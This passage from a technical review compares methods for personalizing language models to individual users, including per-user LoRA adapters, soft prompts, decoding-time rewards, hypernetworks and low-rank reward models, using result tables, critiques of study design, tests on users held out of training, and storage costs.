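Rezk and colleagues print the same P-DPO results for all four model sizes, so they evidently trained P-DPO on one model and repeated the numbers. The paper doesn't state which model, but it was most likely the one with 0.5 billion parameters, which they used for all the other preference training on this dataset. The comparison at 7 billion parameters, where P-DPO has a ROUGE-1 of 0.407 against 0.455 for the unguided model, therefore probably doesn't show how well P-DPO works at that size.

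If so, the only fair comparison is with other results at that size:

| Method, 0.5 billion parameters | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 67.8% | 0.414 |
| Shared reward | 66.4% | 0.414 |
| P-DPO | 77.6% | 0.407 |
| No guidance | – | 0.403 |
| Retrieval prompting | – | 0.400 |

P-DPO's titles were then slightly better than unguided ones and slightly worse than LoRe's. P-DPO ranked existing titles much better than LoRe did, but this didn't visibly improve the titles it generated. The study can't show how a soft prompt compares with retrieval on larger models, where retrieval did best.

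Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieval prompting for models with at least 3 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their results vary between datasets and that ARGS scores unfinished text. GenARM, which was built to avoid doing so, did no better in their test. They left out best-of-N sampling because it is slow. Their reward models had 135 million or 500 million parameters, while some of these methods normally use reward models with 8 billion.

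### Comparisons between other families

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to predict users' choices on three datasets. The datasets covered five annotators of Reddit summaries, the six GPT-4 profiles from Personalized Soups, and eight simulated users whose choices came from existing reward models. A reward-model version of P-RLHF did best on all three, and was up to 6% more accurate than training a separate reward model for each user.

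The value of personalization depended on how much the users disagreed. On the six opposed profiles, the methods differed in accuracy by as much as 36%. On the Reddit summaries, a majority vote matched each annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, and every method except retrieval performed about equally. A developer can calculate this agreement before training if several people have judged the same pairs.

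Sharing data between users also had a drawback for one simulated user, who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model learned this user's preferences, but the P-RLHF reward model learned them only partly, even though it was better on average. If Nora's tastes are unusual, the method that does best on average may not be the best one for her.

Retrieval did about as well as guessing in this study, but it did well on Pref-LaMP. Dong and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, an older model without instruction training, three past choices and asked it to predict the next one. For Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues used newer, instruction-trained models to write titles. The model, the task or both could explain the difference, so neither result applies to retrieval in general.

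*CARD* comes closest to directly testing per-user LoRAs against steering. It compares OPPU with PAD on six writing tasks, using Qwen3-8B for all methods.

| Task, ROUGE-1 | No personalization | Retrieval, better of two versions | Persona-Plug, soft prompt | PAD, steering | OPPU, per-user LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.146 | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| Paper titles | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.464 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
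| Tweets | 0.497 | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.331 | 0.382 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.382 |
| Reddit posts | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Product reviews | 0.292 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.308 | 0.295 |

PAD beat OPPU on five of the six tasks, but the comparison may have been unfair to OPPU. Except on abstracts, OPPU hardly differs from the unpersonalized model. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested OPPU on paper titles in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*. ROUGE-1 was 0.409 with the original model, 0.514 after training on other people's titles, and 0.510 after adding OPPU's personal adapters, so the whole gain came from the training on other people's titles. The OPPU models in *CARD* show no sign of such a gain, so they may have lacked this first round of training or received too little training.

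None of these studies compares a per-user LoRA with attribute settings or with a reward learned from the same user's choices, as in LoRe. None includes adapters made by hypernetworks either. Such comparisons are difficult partly because adapters usually train on texts and rewards on choices, and most datasets contain only one of the two. Pref-LaMP contains both, so a developer could add OPPU to that test without collecting new data.

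### The reward inside an adapter

Per-user adapters and personal rewards are more closely related than their training suggests. The formula behind DPO, which makes the ideal model proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), also works in reverse. Take Nora's personalized model πᵤ and define

r(x, y, u) = β log[πᵤ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Then exp(r/β) is πᵤ/π₀, and multiplying it by π₀ gives πᵤ. So Nora's model is exactly what ideal RLHF training would produce for this reward, even if no one collected any preferences from her. The reward is positive for answers that her adapter made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

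This identity holds for any adapter or soft prompt, but the implied reward may not match what Nora wants. An OPPU adapter learns to imitate her writing, so its implied reward favors text she would write. Bu and colleagues argue that LoRA training keeps the personalized model close to the original, much as the penalty in RLHF does. That may keep the implied reward reasonable, but the adapter still learns from what Nora has written rather than from what she prefers to read.

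Their method, CoPe (Contrasting Personal Preference), uses the implied reward to strengthen an adapter while the model writes. At each step, it considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the personalized model's favorite. It then chooses the token v with the highest

log πᵤ(v) − α log π₀(v).

Here π₀ is the model after training on the task but before training on the user. For α below 1, the score can be rewritten as

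(1 − α) × { log π₀(v) + [1 / (1 − α)] × log[πᵤ(v) / π₀(v)] }.

The expression in braces is the ARGS score with the adapter's implied reward and a weight λ of 1/(1 − α). At α = 0, the weight is 1 and the system uses the personalized model. At α = 0.3, the value used for headlines and paper titles, the weight is 1.43, so CoPe strengthens the adapter's influence by 43%.

Suppose Nora's summary has reached "The report finds that" and her adapter has made "costs" more likely, but not yet the most likely word:

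| Next token | Shared task model | With Nora's adapter | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "expenditure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.80 | −0.65 |
| "costs" | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.56 |

Nora's personalized model would still write "expenditure," but CoPe writes "costs." If π₀, the model hers is compared with, were the untrained original, the comparison would also amplify everything her model had learned about summaries in general. In a test on headlines, that version did worst.

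CoPe also trains the adapter a second time. For each request in the user's history, the task model writes three answers, and CoPe keeps the one with the lowest implied reward. It then uses DPO to make the user's own text more likely relative to that answer, so it doesn't need other users' data for negative examples.

Bu and colleagues tested CoPe with Mistral-7B on the 100 most active users for each task. The table gives ROUGE-L.

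| Task | Task model | OPPU | OPPU with contrast | CoPe, with DPO too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| Paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.461 |

The average improvement over OPPU was 5.7%, nearly all of it on the three tasks with longer texts. The contrast during generation contributed more than the extra training, and an operator can add it to existing adapters without retraining them. The contrast requires two sets of token probabilities at every step, one with the user's adapter and one without.

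CoPe's settings for the long-text tasks include a very strong penalty on repeated words. If OPPU ran without the same penalty, some of CoPe's gains on those tasks may come from less repetition rather than better personalization.

Bu and colleagues also checked whether the implied reward is specific to each user. For ten users, the average reward for a person's own texts was 0.095 with that person's adapter and 0.026 with other people's. But each adapter had been trained on the texts it was scoring, so it would have favored them even if it had only memorized them. Scoring texts left out of training would be a better test.

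The identity also allows the missing comparison between adapters and learned rewards. A developer could calculate the implied reward of Nora's LoRA for pairs of answers she has judged, and report the LoRA's reward accuracy beside LoRe's. Low accuracy for the LoRA would be evidence that she writes differently from what she likes to read.

### Group adapters with a personal correction

CoPe needs a full adapter for each user. *CARD* stores only 128 numbers per user and combines a group LoRA with a personal reward. It sorts people into clusters with similar histories and trains one LoRA for each cluster. The cluster's model then answers requests from each user's history, and CARD treats the user's own text as preferred to the model's answer. Nora's text and the model's answer respond to the same report, so they should differ mostly in style.

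At each step of generation, a shared matrix P condenses the model's internal state h into 128 numbers. The system multiplies each of them by the matching number in the user's vector λᵤ, and a second shared matrix U turns the result into a correction for every candidate token v:

new score of v = score from the cluster model + β × Uᵥ · (Ph ⊙ λᵤ),

where Uᵥ is the row of U for token v and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. The correction acts as a token-level personal reward and takes little computation. If one of the 128 numbers tracked formal wording, Nora's vector could reverse its effect.

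CARD had the best result on ten of the twelve scores in its comparison, and removing parts of it gave these ROUGE-1 scores:

| Version | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.146 | 0.425 | 0.497 |
| Group LoRA without the user vector | 0.148 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| User vector without the group LoRA | 0.207 | 0.449 | 0.507 |
| CARD | 0.218 | 0.459 | 0.521 |

The user vector appears to account for most of the improvement, but its 128 numbers may be getting credit for the effect of the shared matrices, P and U. The matrices do nothing without a vector, so removing it removes the whole correction. They are trained on pairs in which a person always wrote the preferred text and a model wrote the other. Rezk and colleagues dropped this kind of pair from Pref-LaMP because classifiers trained on it learned to recognize machine writing. CARD's correction could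 therefore raise ROUGE for every user by making headlines sound less like a model's.

Two other results fit this explanation. With five items of history, CARD reached about 0.216 on headlines, almost the same as with the user's full history. The gain also depended heavily on vector size, falling to 0.149 with 32 numbers and 0.183 with 256, which suggests that the shared matrices are sensitive to how they are set up. Testing each user with someone else's vector would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

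CARD's prompts also include items from the user's history, although the paper presents the method as an alternative to putting raw data in the prompt. CARD's lead over OPPU therefore combines the effects of the history, the group LoRA and the correction.

The group LoRA improved human ratings more than ROUGE scores. Judges scored its output 70% to 94% higher for personalization than the unpersonalized model's. But the judges were not the users, and they can apparently reward an exaggerated version of someone's style, since they rated CARD's paper titles as 10.5% more personalized than the titles the researchers had actually written.

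### A soft prompt under a style instruction

A user who has a personal module may still want to set an attribute for one request. Nora might ask for a detailed, reflective summary to send to a colleague, although her module has learned to keep summaries short. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned personalization and explicitly requested styles often conflict, and proposes a soft prompt called PsPLUG to balance them.

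PsPLUG places three vectors before the request. One is the same for everyone, one comes from a written profile of the user, and one comes from the request itself. Shared networks compute the last two, and the language model stays frozen. During training, the model first answers a request following a style instruction, without information about the user. PsPLUG then learns to make the user's own text more likely relative to that answer, using a loss like DPO's. This is meant to store only what distinguishes the user from a generic writer who follows the same instruction.

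Song and colleagues tested four instructions with Qwen3-8B. The table gives ROUGE-1 for paper titles, measured against the titles that the researchers had written.

| Instruction | No personalization | Retrieval | Persona-Plug | PsPLUG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.463 |
| Warm and humorous | 0.248 | 0.259 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| Sharply critical | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.422 | 0.441 |
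| Concise and formal | 0.441 | 0.464 | 0.471 | 0.465 |
| Reflective and elaborate | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.322 | 0.346 |

Retrieval lost much of its overlap with the users' titles under three of the instructions, while both soft prompts held up far better. PsPLUG's lead over Persona-Plug, the older soft prompt, was small. On headlines and tweets, the differences between methods were much smaller, and retrieval sometimes did best. (The table of results also contains an error: PsPLUG's ROUGE-L for elaborate titles is 0.385, higher than its ROUGE-1, which is impossible.)

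High overlap is ambiguous in this test because the researchers did not write their original titles to be humorous, so a model that ignored the request for humor would score well. PsPLUG's training may even encourage this, because the preferred text is always the one the user wrote without any instruction. PsPLUG's titles overlapped with the originals slightly more when it was asked for humor than when it was given no instruction.

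For tweets, Song and colleagues therefore had people and a language model judge style and personalization separately. PsPLUG had the highest style scores under all four instructions and was at or near the top for personalization in most cases. This is better evidence that it can follow a style instruction and personalize at the same time, though only for very short texts. The people and the language model disagreed most about the elaborate style.

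The operator can also adjust the balance by multiplying the user's vector by a number α. Setting α to 0 removes the vector's influence, and values above 1 strengthen it. Concise writing changed little as α varied, but elaborate titles got much worse at high values, so a single value may not suit every instruction.

The study tested OPPU only without style instructions. OPPU tagged movies more accurately than PsPLUG (42.5% against 39.2%) but had lower ROUGE scores on all three writing tasks. None of these studies tested how well a per-user LoRA follows an instruction that contradicts the user's habits. If Nora asks for a detailed summary, her LoRA might still keep it to four sentences, so her operator would need to test such requests before offering both controls together.

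## How well the methods work for users absent from training

Researchers have tested most of these methods on people absent from training, but those people supplied very different amounts of data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of a hypernetwork small enough to run on a phone. The table groups the main tests by what the system does for a new user.

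| What the system does | Method | Data from each newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Trains something for the newcomer | OPPU | 56 to 960 past items on average, depending on the task |
| Trains something for the newcomer | LINEUP | One past item, up to the full history |
| Trains something for the newcomer | LoRe | About 4, 9 or 50 choices |
| Computes an adapter from the history | P2P | A summary of the history and two retrieved items |
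| Computes an adapter from the history | On-device hypernetwork | 8 past items |
| Computes an adapter from the history | LatentPersonal | 1 to 8 past exchanges |
| Computes an adapter from a description | P2P, in two further tests | A ready-made profile, no history |
| Uses what all users have in common | P-RLHF | None |

In the last row, P-RLHF gives the newcomer its shared soft prompt, so nothing is personal until the person supplies some data.

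### P2P on random and dissimilar users

In the P2P study, Tan and colleagues kept two groups of people out of training. They picked the first at random. For the second, they turned each person's profile into a vector, clustered the vectors, and excluded everyone in small clusters far from the others. Most tasks had 100 or 200 test users in each group, but movie tagging had only about 90 and news categorization 32. The base model was the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B.

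The accuracy in this table is an average over citations, movie tags and news categories. ROUGE-1 is an average over six writing tasks, and the rating error is in stars.

| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, dissimilar users | ROUGE-1, random | ROUGE-1, dissimilar | Rating error, random | Rating error, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.5% | 53.2% | 0.287 | 0.294 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
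| Two retrieved items in the prompt | 50.7% | 53.4% | 0.301 | 0.319 | 0.553 | 0.594 |
| Summary and retrieved items in the prompt | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.312 | 0.329 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.344 | 0.290 |
| One shared LoRA | 52.2% | 53.6% | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.398 | 0.410 |
| OPPU | 56.8% | 52.8% | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.281 | 0.198 |
| P2P | 58.0% | 58.1% | 0.322 | 0.326 | 0.383 | 0.258 |

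P2P remained effective for dissimilar users. Its accuracy was 4.9 points above the base model's for these users, compared with 7.5 points for random users. Its gain in ROUGE-1 was almost the same for both groups, and its improvement on ratings was three times as large for dissimilar users as for random ones.

However, the two groups differ in more than their distance from the training users. OPPU never uses the training users, so this distance can't affect it, yet its accuracy fell from 56.8% to 52.8%. The whole drop came from news categorization, where OPPU went from 78.1% to 55.8% on two sets of 32 people. Comparing methods within a group is therefore safer than comparing one method's scores between groups.

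In the dissimilar group, P2P performed about as well as putting the full history in the prompt. It was slightly better in classification, slightly worse in writing and better on ratings. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the full history did better in classification too, scoring 54.9% to P2P's 53.3%.

In a test on 217 reviews by dissimilar users, OPPU had the lowest average rating error, 0.198 stars compared with 0.258 for P2P. With the smaller model, OPPU's error was 0.635 and P2P's was 0.239, so an operator couldn't count on OPPU's advantage from these results alone.

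The comparison also put OPPU at a disadvantage, because Tan and colleagues left out the original method's first round of training on other people's data. They trained each OPPU adapter from scratch on one person's history. OPPU scored below the base model on tweets (0.379 against 0.392) and on Reddit posts (0.209 against 0.284). P2P, by contrast, had been trained on all these tasks with data from thousands of other people. A shared LoRA with a personal one on top would have been a closer match, but the study doesn't include it.

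### Variety, numbers and newcomers with only a description

Variety among the training users helped P2P more than their number did. Training on a fifth of them worked almost as well as training on all of them, perhaps because a random fifth of several thousand people still includes most kinds of user. Using only a fifth might hurt performance more in a task such as news categorization, which had only 253 training users.

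*MoF* (2026) also suggests that a method can learn to personalize from few users. MoF works with models whose weights are inaccessible and needs no training for new users. After training on 100 users, it beat both retrieval and an unpersonalized prompt on 1,000 new users. When trained on only 30 or 50 users, depending on the test, it still outperformed an older method, HYDRA, that was trained on 100.

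Two further tests of P2P cover people who have no history, only a written profile of their background and personality. The model had to write a Reddit post or a reaction to a news article as that person would. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for personalization.

| Method | Reddit, random | Reddit, dissimilar | News reactions, random | News reactions, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.86 | 1.55 |
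| Profile in the prompt | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| One shared LoRA | 1.98 | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| P2P | 2.21 | 2.15 | 2.03 | 1.65 |

P2P had the best score in every column, but the scoring guide defines a 2 as "minimal personalization." For dissimilar Reddit users, the shared LoRA achieved two thirds of P2P's gain without any information about the person. The news test had only ten people in each group. Judging by these scores, Nora would probably notice little difference if she gave such a system a paragraph about herself on her first day.

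### OPPU and P2P on heavy users

Sui and colleagues also compared the two methods on OPPU's original test users, the most active people in each task, and this time OPPU usually performed better.

| Task and score | Original Llama-2-7B | Task model | Retrieval | P2P | OPPU | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags, accuracy | 3.2% | 47.0% | 55.2% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories, accuracy | 35.5% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
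| Product ratings, error in stars | 1.342 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.156 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.131 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The task model was trained on other people's data but not personalized. OPPU correctly tagged about 320 more of the 3,302 movies than P2P did. In the P2P study, P2P had led OPPU on movie tagging by 5.1 points for random users and 7.2 for dissimilar ones. Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal.

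The first difference between the studies is the starting point. Sui and colleagues trained OPPU on the task before personalizing it, as is usual for that method. The effect is visible in writing Reddit posts, where OPPU lowered ROUGE-1 in the P2P study but raised the task model's score from 0.233 to 0.260 in a separate test by Sui and colleagues. *WASP* (2026), a newer method that also generates adapters, follows OPPU in training on the task first, so that its results don't mix personalization with learning the answer format.

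The base models differ too. The original Llama-2-7B tagged 3.2% of movies correctly, worse than guessing among 15 tags, so it must often have answered with something that wasn't a tag. Qwen2.5-7B could already follow the instruction and reached 34.5% on random users before any training. Training an adapter from scratch is less of a handicap with Qwen2.5-7B than with Llama-2-7B, but the adapter still has to learn the task from one person.

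OPPU's test users also had long histories, which should favor OPPU because it trains on every item, while P2P compresses the history into one vector. However, Tan and colleagues report that P2P stayed close to OPPU at every history length in their own study.

Finally, Sui and colleagues trained P2P on the less active users and tested it on the most active, who may well behave differently. For movie tags, it was trained on data from only 829 people. The published results aren't enough to separate these causes, but the missing first round is the clearest one, because it explains why OPPU scored below an untrained model in the P2P study but never below the task model here.

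LINEUP's lead over OPPU is convincing in movie tagging but less so for ratings, where the test is very small. Sui and colleagues also selected LINEUP's settings separately for each task but ran the competing methods using the published code for each. As in the P2P study, the researchers' own method performed best, and nobody has yet compared LINEUP and P2P on the dissimilar users.

### From one past item to several hundred

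Sui and colleagues also shortened the histories, keeping only each user's earliest items (from one to 32) and leaving the test requests unchanged. The table shows accuracy on news categories, where the full history averages 220 articles.

| Method | 1 item | 8 items | 32 items | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Retrieval | 75.0% | 77.0% | 78.8% | 81.7% |
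| PerFit | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| OPPU | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| LINEUP | 80.6% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 82.2% |

Personalizing from a short history can make a model perform worse. With one article from the user, PerFit, which learns a shift in the model's representations for each user, scored 10 points below the unpersonalized model. With 32 articles, it was still 6 points below. Retrieval also needed more than 16 articles to outperform the unpersonalized model. If Nora had written only one article about water, the unpersonalized model would probably have worked better for her than either method.

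LINEUP gained 2.3 points from the first item in a user's history and only 1.6 more from all the others. Sui and colleagues conclude that its shared factors contain most of what a new user needs, so one item is enough to choose among them. The rest of the history looks more useful under macro-F1, which gives rare categories equal weight. LINEUP's macro-F1 rose from 0.560 with one item to 0.588 with 32, the same as retrieval, and to 0.621 with the full history.

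The results for headlines raise doubt about this explanation. OPPU scored 0.215 with one past headline and 0.216 with an average of 270, while the task model scored 0.186. An adapter can hardly learn a journalist's style from one headline, so nearly all of OPPU's lead must have another cause, such as a difference in how the researchers prompted or ran the two models. LINEUP shows the same pattern, scoring 0.219 with one headline and 0.222 with all of them. Its shared factors also had extra training on headlines, which could raise its score for any journalist.

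If LINEUP still scored 0.219 with an empty history or another user's headline, the user's first history item would have contributed nothing to the score, but Sui and colleagues report neither test. They also left P2P out of this experiment because their version of it used profiles written from complete histories.

The test users were heavy users whose records the researchers had shortened. People who have written only one article may differ from heavy users in other ways, and an operator will serve many more of these people than heavy users.

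### Eight examples on a phone

Augenstein and colleagues tested newcomers with eight past items each. Their hypernetwork reads the items with the same language model that it personalizes, with a small LoRA attached, and averages the result into one vector. For each LoRA matrix M it then computes 16 numbers from that vector and mixes 16 learned matrices:

M = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₁₆M₁₆.

The learned matrices are the same for everyone, as LINEUP's factors are. Like P2P's, the hypernetwork is trained to reduce the generated adapter's error on other items from the same person. The adapted model also learns to imitate a second model that has the person's examples in its prompt.

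The tests used two small models, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and an older Gemma with about 2.5 billion. This table gives ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 with rank-32 LoRAs.

| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.054 |
| Base model with examples in the prompt | 0.233 | 0.190 | 0.060 |
| One shared LoRA | 0.334 | 0.269 | 0.419 |
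| Shared LoRA trained to use examples in the prompt | 0.338 | 0.267 | 0.417 |
| Per-user LoRA, starting from the shared one | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0.419 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.348 | 0.282 | 0.423 |

The hypernetwork had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and rank. In the setting shown here, it improved on the shared LoRA for 87% of reviewers and 83% of Reddit writers, but only 53% of researchers. The per-user LoRA improved results for about half the people in each task. It had only two training steps, so this result tests adapters with very little data and doesn't show how well they work for users with hundreds of items.

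Augenstein and colleagues also gave each reviewer an adapter generated from another reviewer's items, a test that most personalization studies lack. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.348 to 0.331, slightly below the shared LoRA's 0.334, so the gain depends on having the right person's examples. Some of it may come from what people review, since one person's past reviews are often of similar products. Swapping adapters only between people who review the same kind of product would show how much of the gain comes from style.

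The hypernetwork improved ROUGE-1 for 83% of Reddit writers, meaning that its posts overlapped more with what they wrote, but it beat the shared LoRA on cross-entropy for only 5%. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P over the tokens the person wrote, so the hypernetwork's higher values mean that it assigned most writers' actual posts a lower probability than the shared LoRA did.

Another version of the hypernetwork resolves most of this conflict. It uses a penalty to keep the 16 numbers small instead of imitating a second model. On Reddit posts it scored 0.277, between the shared LoRA and the first version, and it improved cross-entropy for 91% of people. Its gain on both measures is better evidence of personalization than a larger gain on only one would be.

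### Learning a newcomer's reward from a few choices

Fitting a personal reward model requires a user's choices rather than texts. Bose and colleagues divided the people in each dataset into training users and new users, then fitted only the weights for each new user. The table gives reward accuracy. The Reddit dataset consists of comparisons of summaries, with 150 choices from each training user.

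| Reward | PRISM, people in training | PRISM, newcomers with about 4 choices | Reddit, newcomers with 50 choices | Simulated newcomers with 9 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 58.8% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 76.1% |
| One reward for everyone | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% | 86.5% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% | 86.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

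On PRISM, LoRe was as accurate for new users as for users in the training data, while PAL was nearly 12 points less accurate for new users. LoRe's accuracy also rose steadily as new users supplied more choices, but VPL's and PAL's barely changed.

It is surprising that four choices should be worth ten points over the single reward. Write e for the 4,096 numbers that describe a prompt and an answer. LoRe's reward for a user with weights w is

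w · (Ae) = (Aᵀw) · e,

which amounts to one list of 4,096 weights. The single reward in this comparison has exactly the same form. Four choices can't say much about which list suits a newcomer, so either LoRe needs very little information or its shared part is simply a better reward for everyone. Giving every newcomer the average weights would distinguish the two.

The small training set is another reason for caution. The 643 people made an average of 3.84 choices each, so the reward models trained on about 2,500 pairs, fewer than the 4,096 weights in even the simplest model. Such a model can fit all its training pairs and still predict badly, so details of the training could easily produce large differences in results. When Rezk and colleagues tested reward models on PRISM users absent from training, a shared model did better than every personal one.

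When Bose and colleagues raised the number of choices from each training user in the Reddit data from 100 to 150, the single reward's accuracy for new users rose from 60.0% to 64.3%, while LoRe's rose only from 66.2% to 66.7%. The extra data from other people cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4, so part of the apparent benefit of personalization came from using scarce data well.

Two later studies contradict Bose and colleagues on which method works best for users who have made few choices. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), VPL and another method that takes a new user's choices as input did better than LoRe, which improved noticeably only with more examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines shared rewards like LoRe's with an encoder that infers each user's weights. This method was the most accurate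 even with a single choice, though LoRe and PReF caught up somewhat as the number of choices grew. An encoder has an advantage when choices are few because it is trained on many people's choices and can use one choice to predict what usually goes with it.

### Task training, shared structure and personal data

Several of these tests include both an untrained model and a model trained on other people's data, so readers can tell how much of the gain comes from learning the task and how much from personalization.

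| Test | Gain from task training alone | Further gain with personalization |
|---|---|---|
| LINEUP, movie tags | 43.8 points | 17.5 points |
| LINEUP, news categories | 42.8 points | 3.9 points |
| LINEUP, headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| On-device hypernetwork, product reviews, ROUGE-1 | 0.103 | 0.014 |
| On-device hypernetwork, Reddit posts, ROUGE-1 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| On-device hypernetwork, paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.364 | 0.004 |
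| P2P, 3-billion model, dissimilar users, classification | 5.0 points | 8.3 points |
| P2P, 7-billion model, dissimilar users, classification | 0.4 points | 4.5 points |

For the older or smaller models, task training accounts for most of the improvement, and new users get this benefit without supplying any data. Task training contributes much less when the model can already do the task, as the two P2P rows show, though Tan and colleagues also trained one LoRA on ten tasks together, which probably weakened it. To show that personalization helps, a personalized model therefore needs to beat a shared model with the same training, not just an untrained one.

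Shared structure, such as LINEUP's factors or a hypernetwork's learned matrices, matters most when a new user has little data. With eight examples, the on-device hypernetwork gained about ten times as much on reviews as a per-user LoRA trained on the same examples, because it had learned from thousands of other people which changes to the model tend to go with which kinds of text. However, not every way of sharing works. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) reports a negative result for a frozen model that can use what it learned from other people only through its prompt.

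A new user's data becomes more useful as it accumulates, but how much of it a method can use depends on the method's design. PerFit scored 13.9 points higher on news categorization with a user's full history than with one article, while LINEUP scored 1.6 points higher. P2P's results hardly changed when Tan and colleagues varied the number of retrieved items from none to 32. An operator who starts Nora on a generated adapter may therefore want to compare it with a trained one after she has written a few dozen summaries.

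### Newcomers who resemble the training data

The test users in these studies were absent from training, but they used the same website as the training users and did the same task in the same format. Even Tan and colleagues' dissimilar users were movie taggers or Amazon reviewers like the rest. None of these studies trained a model on one service's users and tested it on another's, which is the situation a company faces when it has no data of its own yet. Augenstein and colleagues therefore recommend training on a product's actual users while protecting their privacy.

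The studies also cover only one task per person. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that each user in the movie data only tags movies, so P2P has not been tested on inferring how someone writes from how they rate. Nora might reasonably expect a system given her summaries to write emails the way she likes them. *PRISP* (2026) tested a change of task and found that methods that reuse other people's LoRAs transferred poorly to tasks those LoRAs had not covered. PRISP does not use other people's LoRAs and adapts to the new task from the newcomer's data alone, with between one and 50 examples.

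Some tests use new preferences instead of new people. PAD was tested on eight unfamiliar preferences, which were written descriptions not tied to any users. LoRe's simulated new users are closer to people because each makes a series of choices, but they are all weighted mixtures of the same ten reward models. In the setting that Bose and colleagues call very diverse, each simulated user follows one of the ten models almost exactly, so with 1,000 users in training, nearly every new user had about a hundred close matches there. LoRe's accuracy of 93.3% shows that it can recognize a familiar preference from nine choices, but doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

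Unusual users remain the hardest case. Augenstein and colleagues expect their hypernetwork to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly and think only training on that user's data would help much. This prediction is still untested. P2P did beat OPPU on dissimilar users, but OPPU lacked its first round of training in that comparison. Averages can also hide users who don't benefit. In the on-device study, the generated adapter failed to improve on the shared LoRA for 13% of reviewers and 17% of Reddit writers, and the results don't show whether these were the people least like those in training.

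## Storage, speed, updates, privacy and safety

An operator has to store, set up and run a personalization method for every user, and any user may later change their mind or ask the operator to delete their data.

### Storage for 1,024 users

Sui and colleagues calculated how much space several methods need for the news task. At two bytes per number, the total for N users is

storage in bytes = 2 × (shared numbers + N × numbers per user).

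| Method | Shared by everyone | Each user | 1,024 users | One million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPU | 12.6 MB | 8.39 MB | 8.60 GB | 8.4 TB |
| PerFit | 2.4 MB | 1.57 MB | 1.61 GB | 1.6 TB |
| P2P | 615 MB | None | 615 MB | 615 MB |
| LINEUP | 151 MB | 16 bytes | 151 MB | 167 MB |

The last column applies the same formula to a larger service. Users share nearly all of LINEUP's total storage, since 1,024 eight-number codes take up only 16 KB. LINEUP needs less space than OPPU with 17 or more users, because (151.2 − 12.6) / 8.39 = 16.5, and less than PerFit with 95 or more.

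The formula leaves out some large items. LINEUP and P2P also need each user's history, or something computed from it. Users in this task have 220 past articles on average. If each article took up 2 KB, 1,024 histories would need 450 MB, three times LINEUP's total. P2P uses a separate embedding model, which in the original study has four billion parameters and takes up about 8 GB, nearly as much as 1,024 OPPU adapters.

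LoRAs in general use are much larger than OPPU's. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public LoRAs. Three quarters adapted all seven large matrices in each layer, and fewer than a tenth adapted only the query and value matrices, as OPPU does. The median file for a model with eight billion parameters was 168 MB, 20 times the size of an OPPU adapter, partly because most files store each number in four bytes.

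### Setting up a new user

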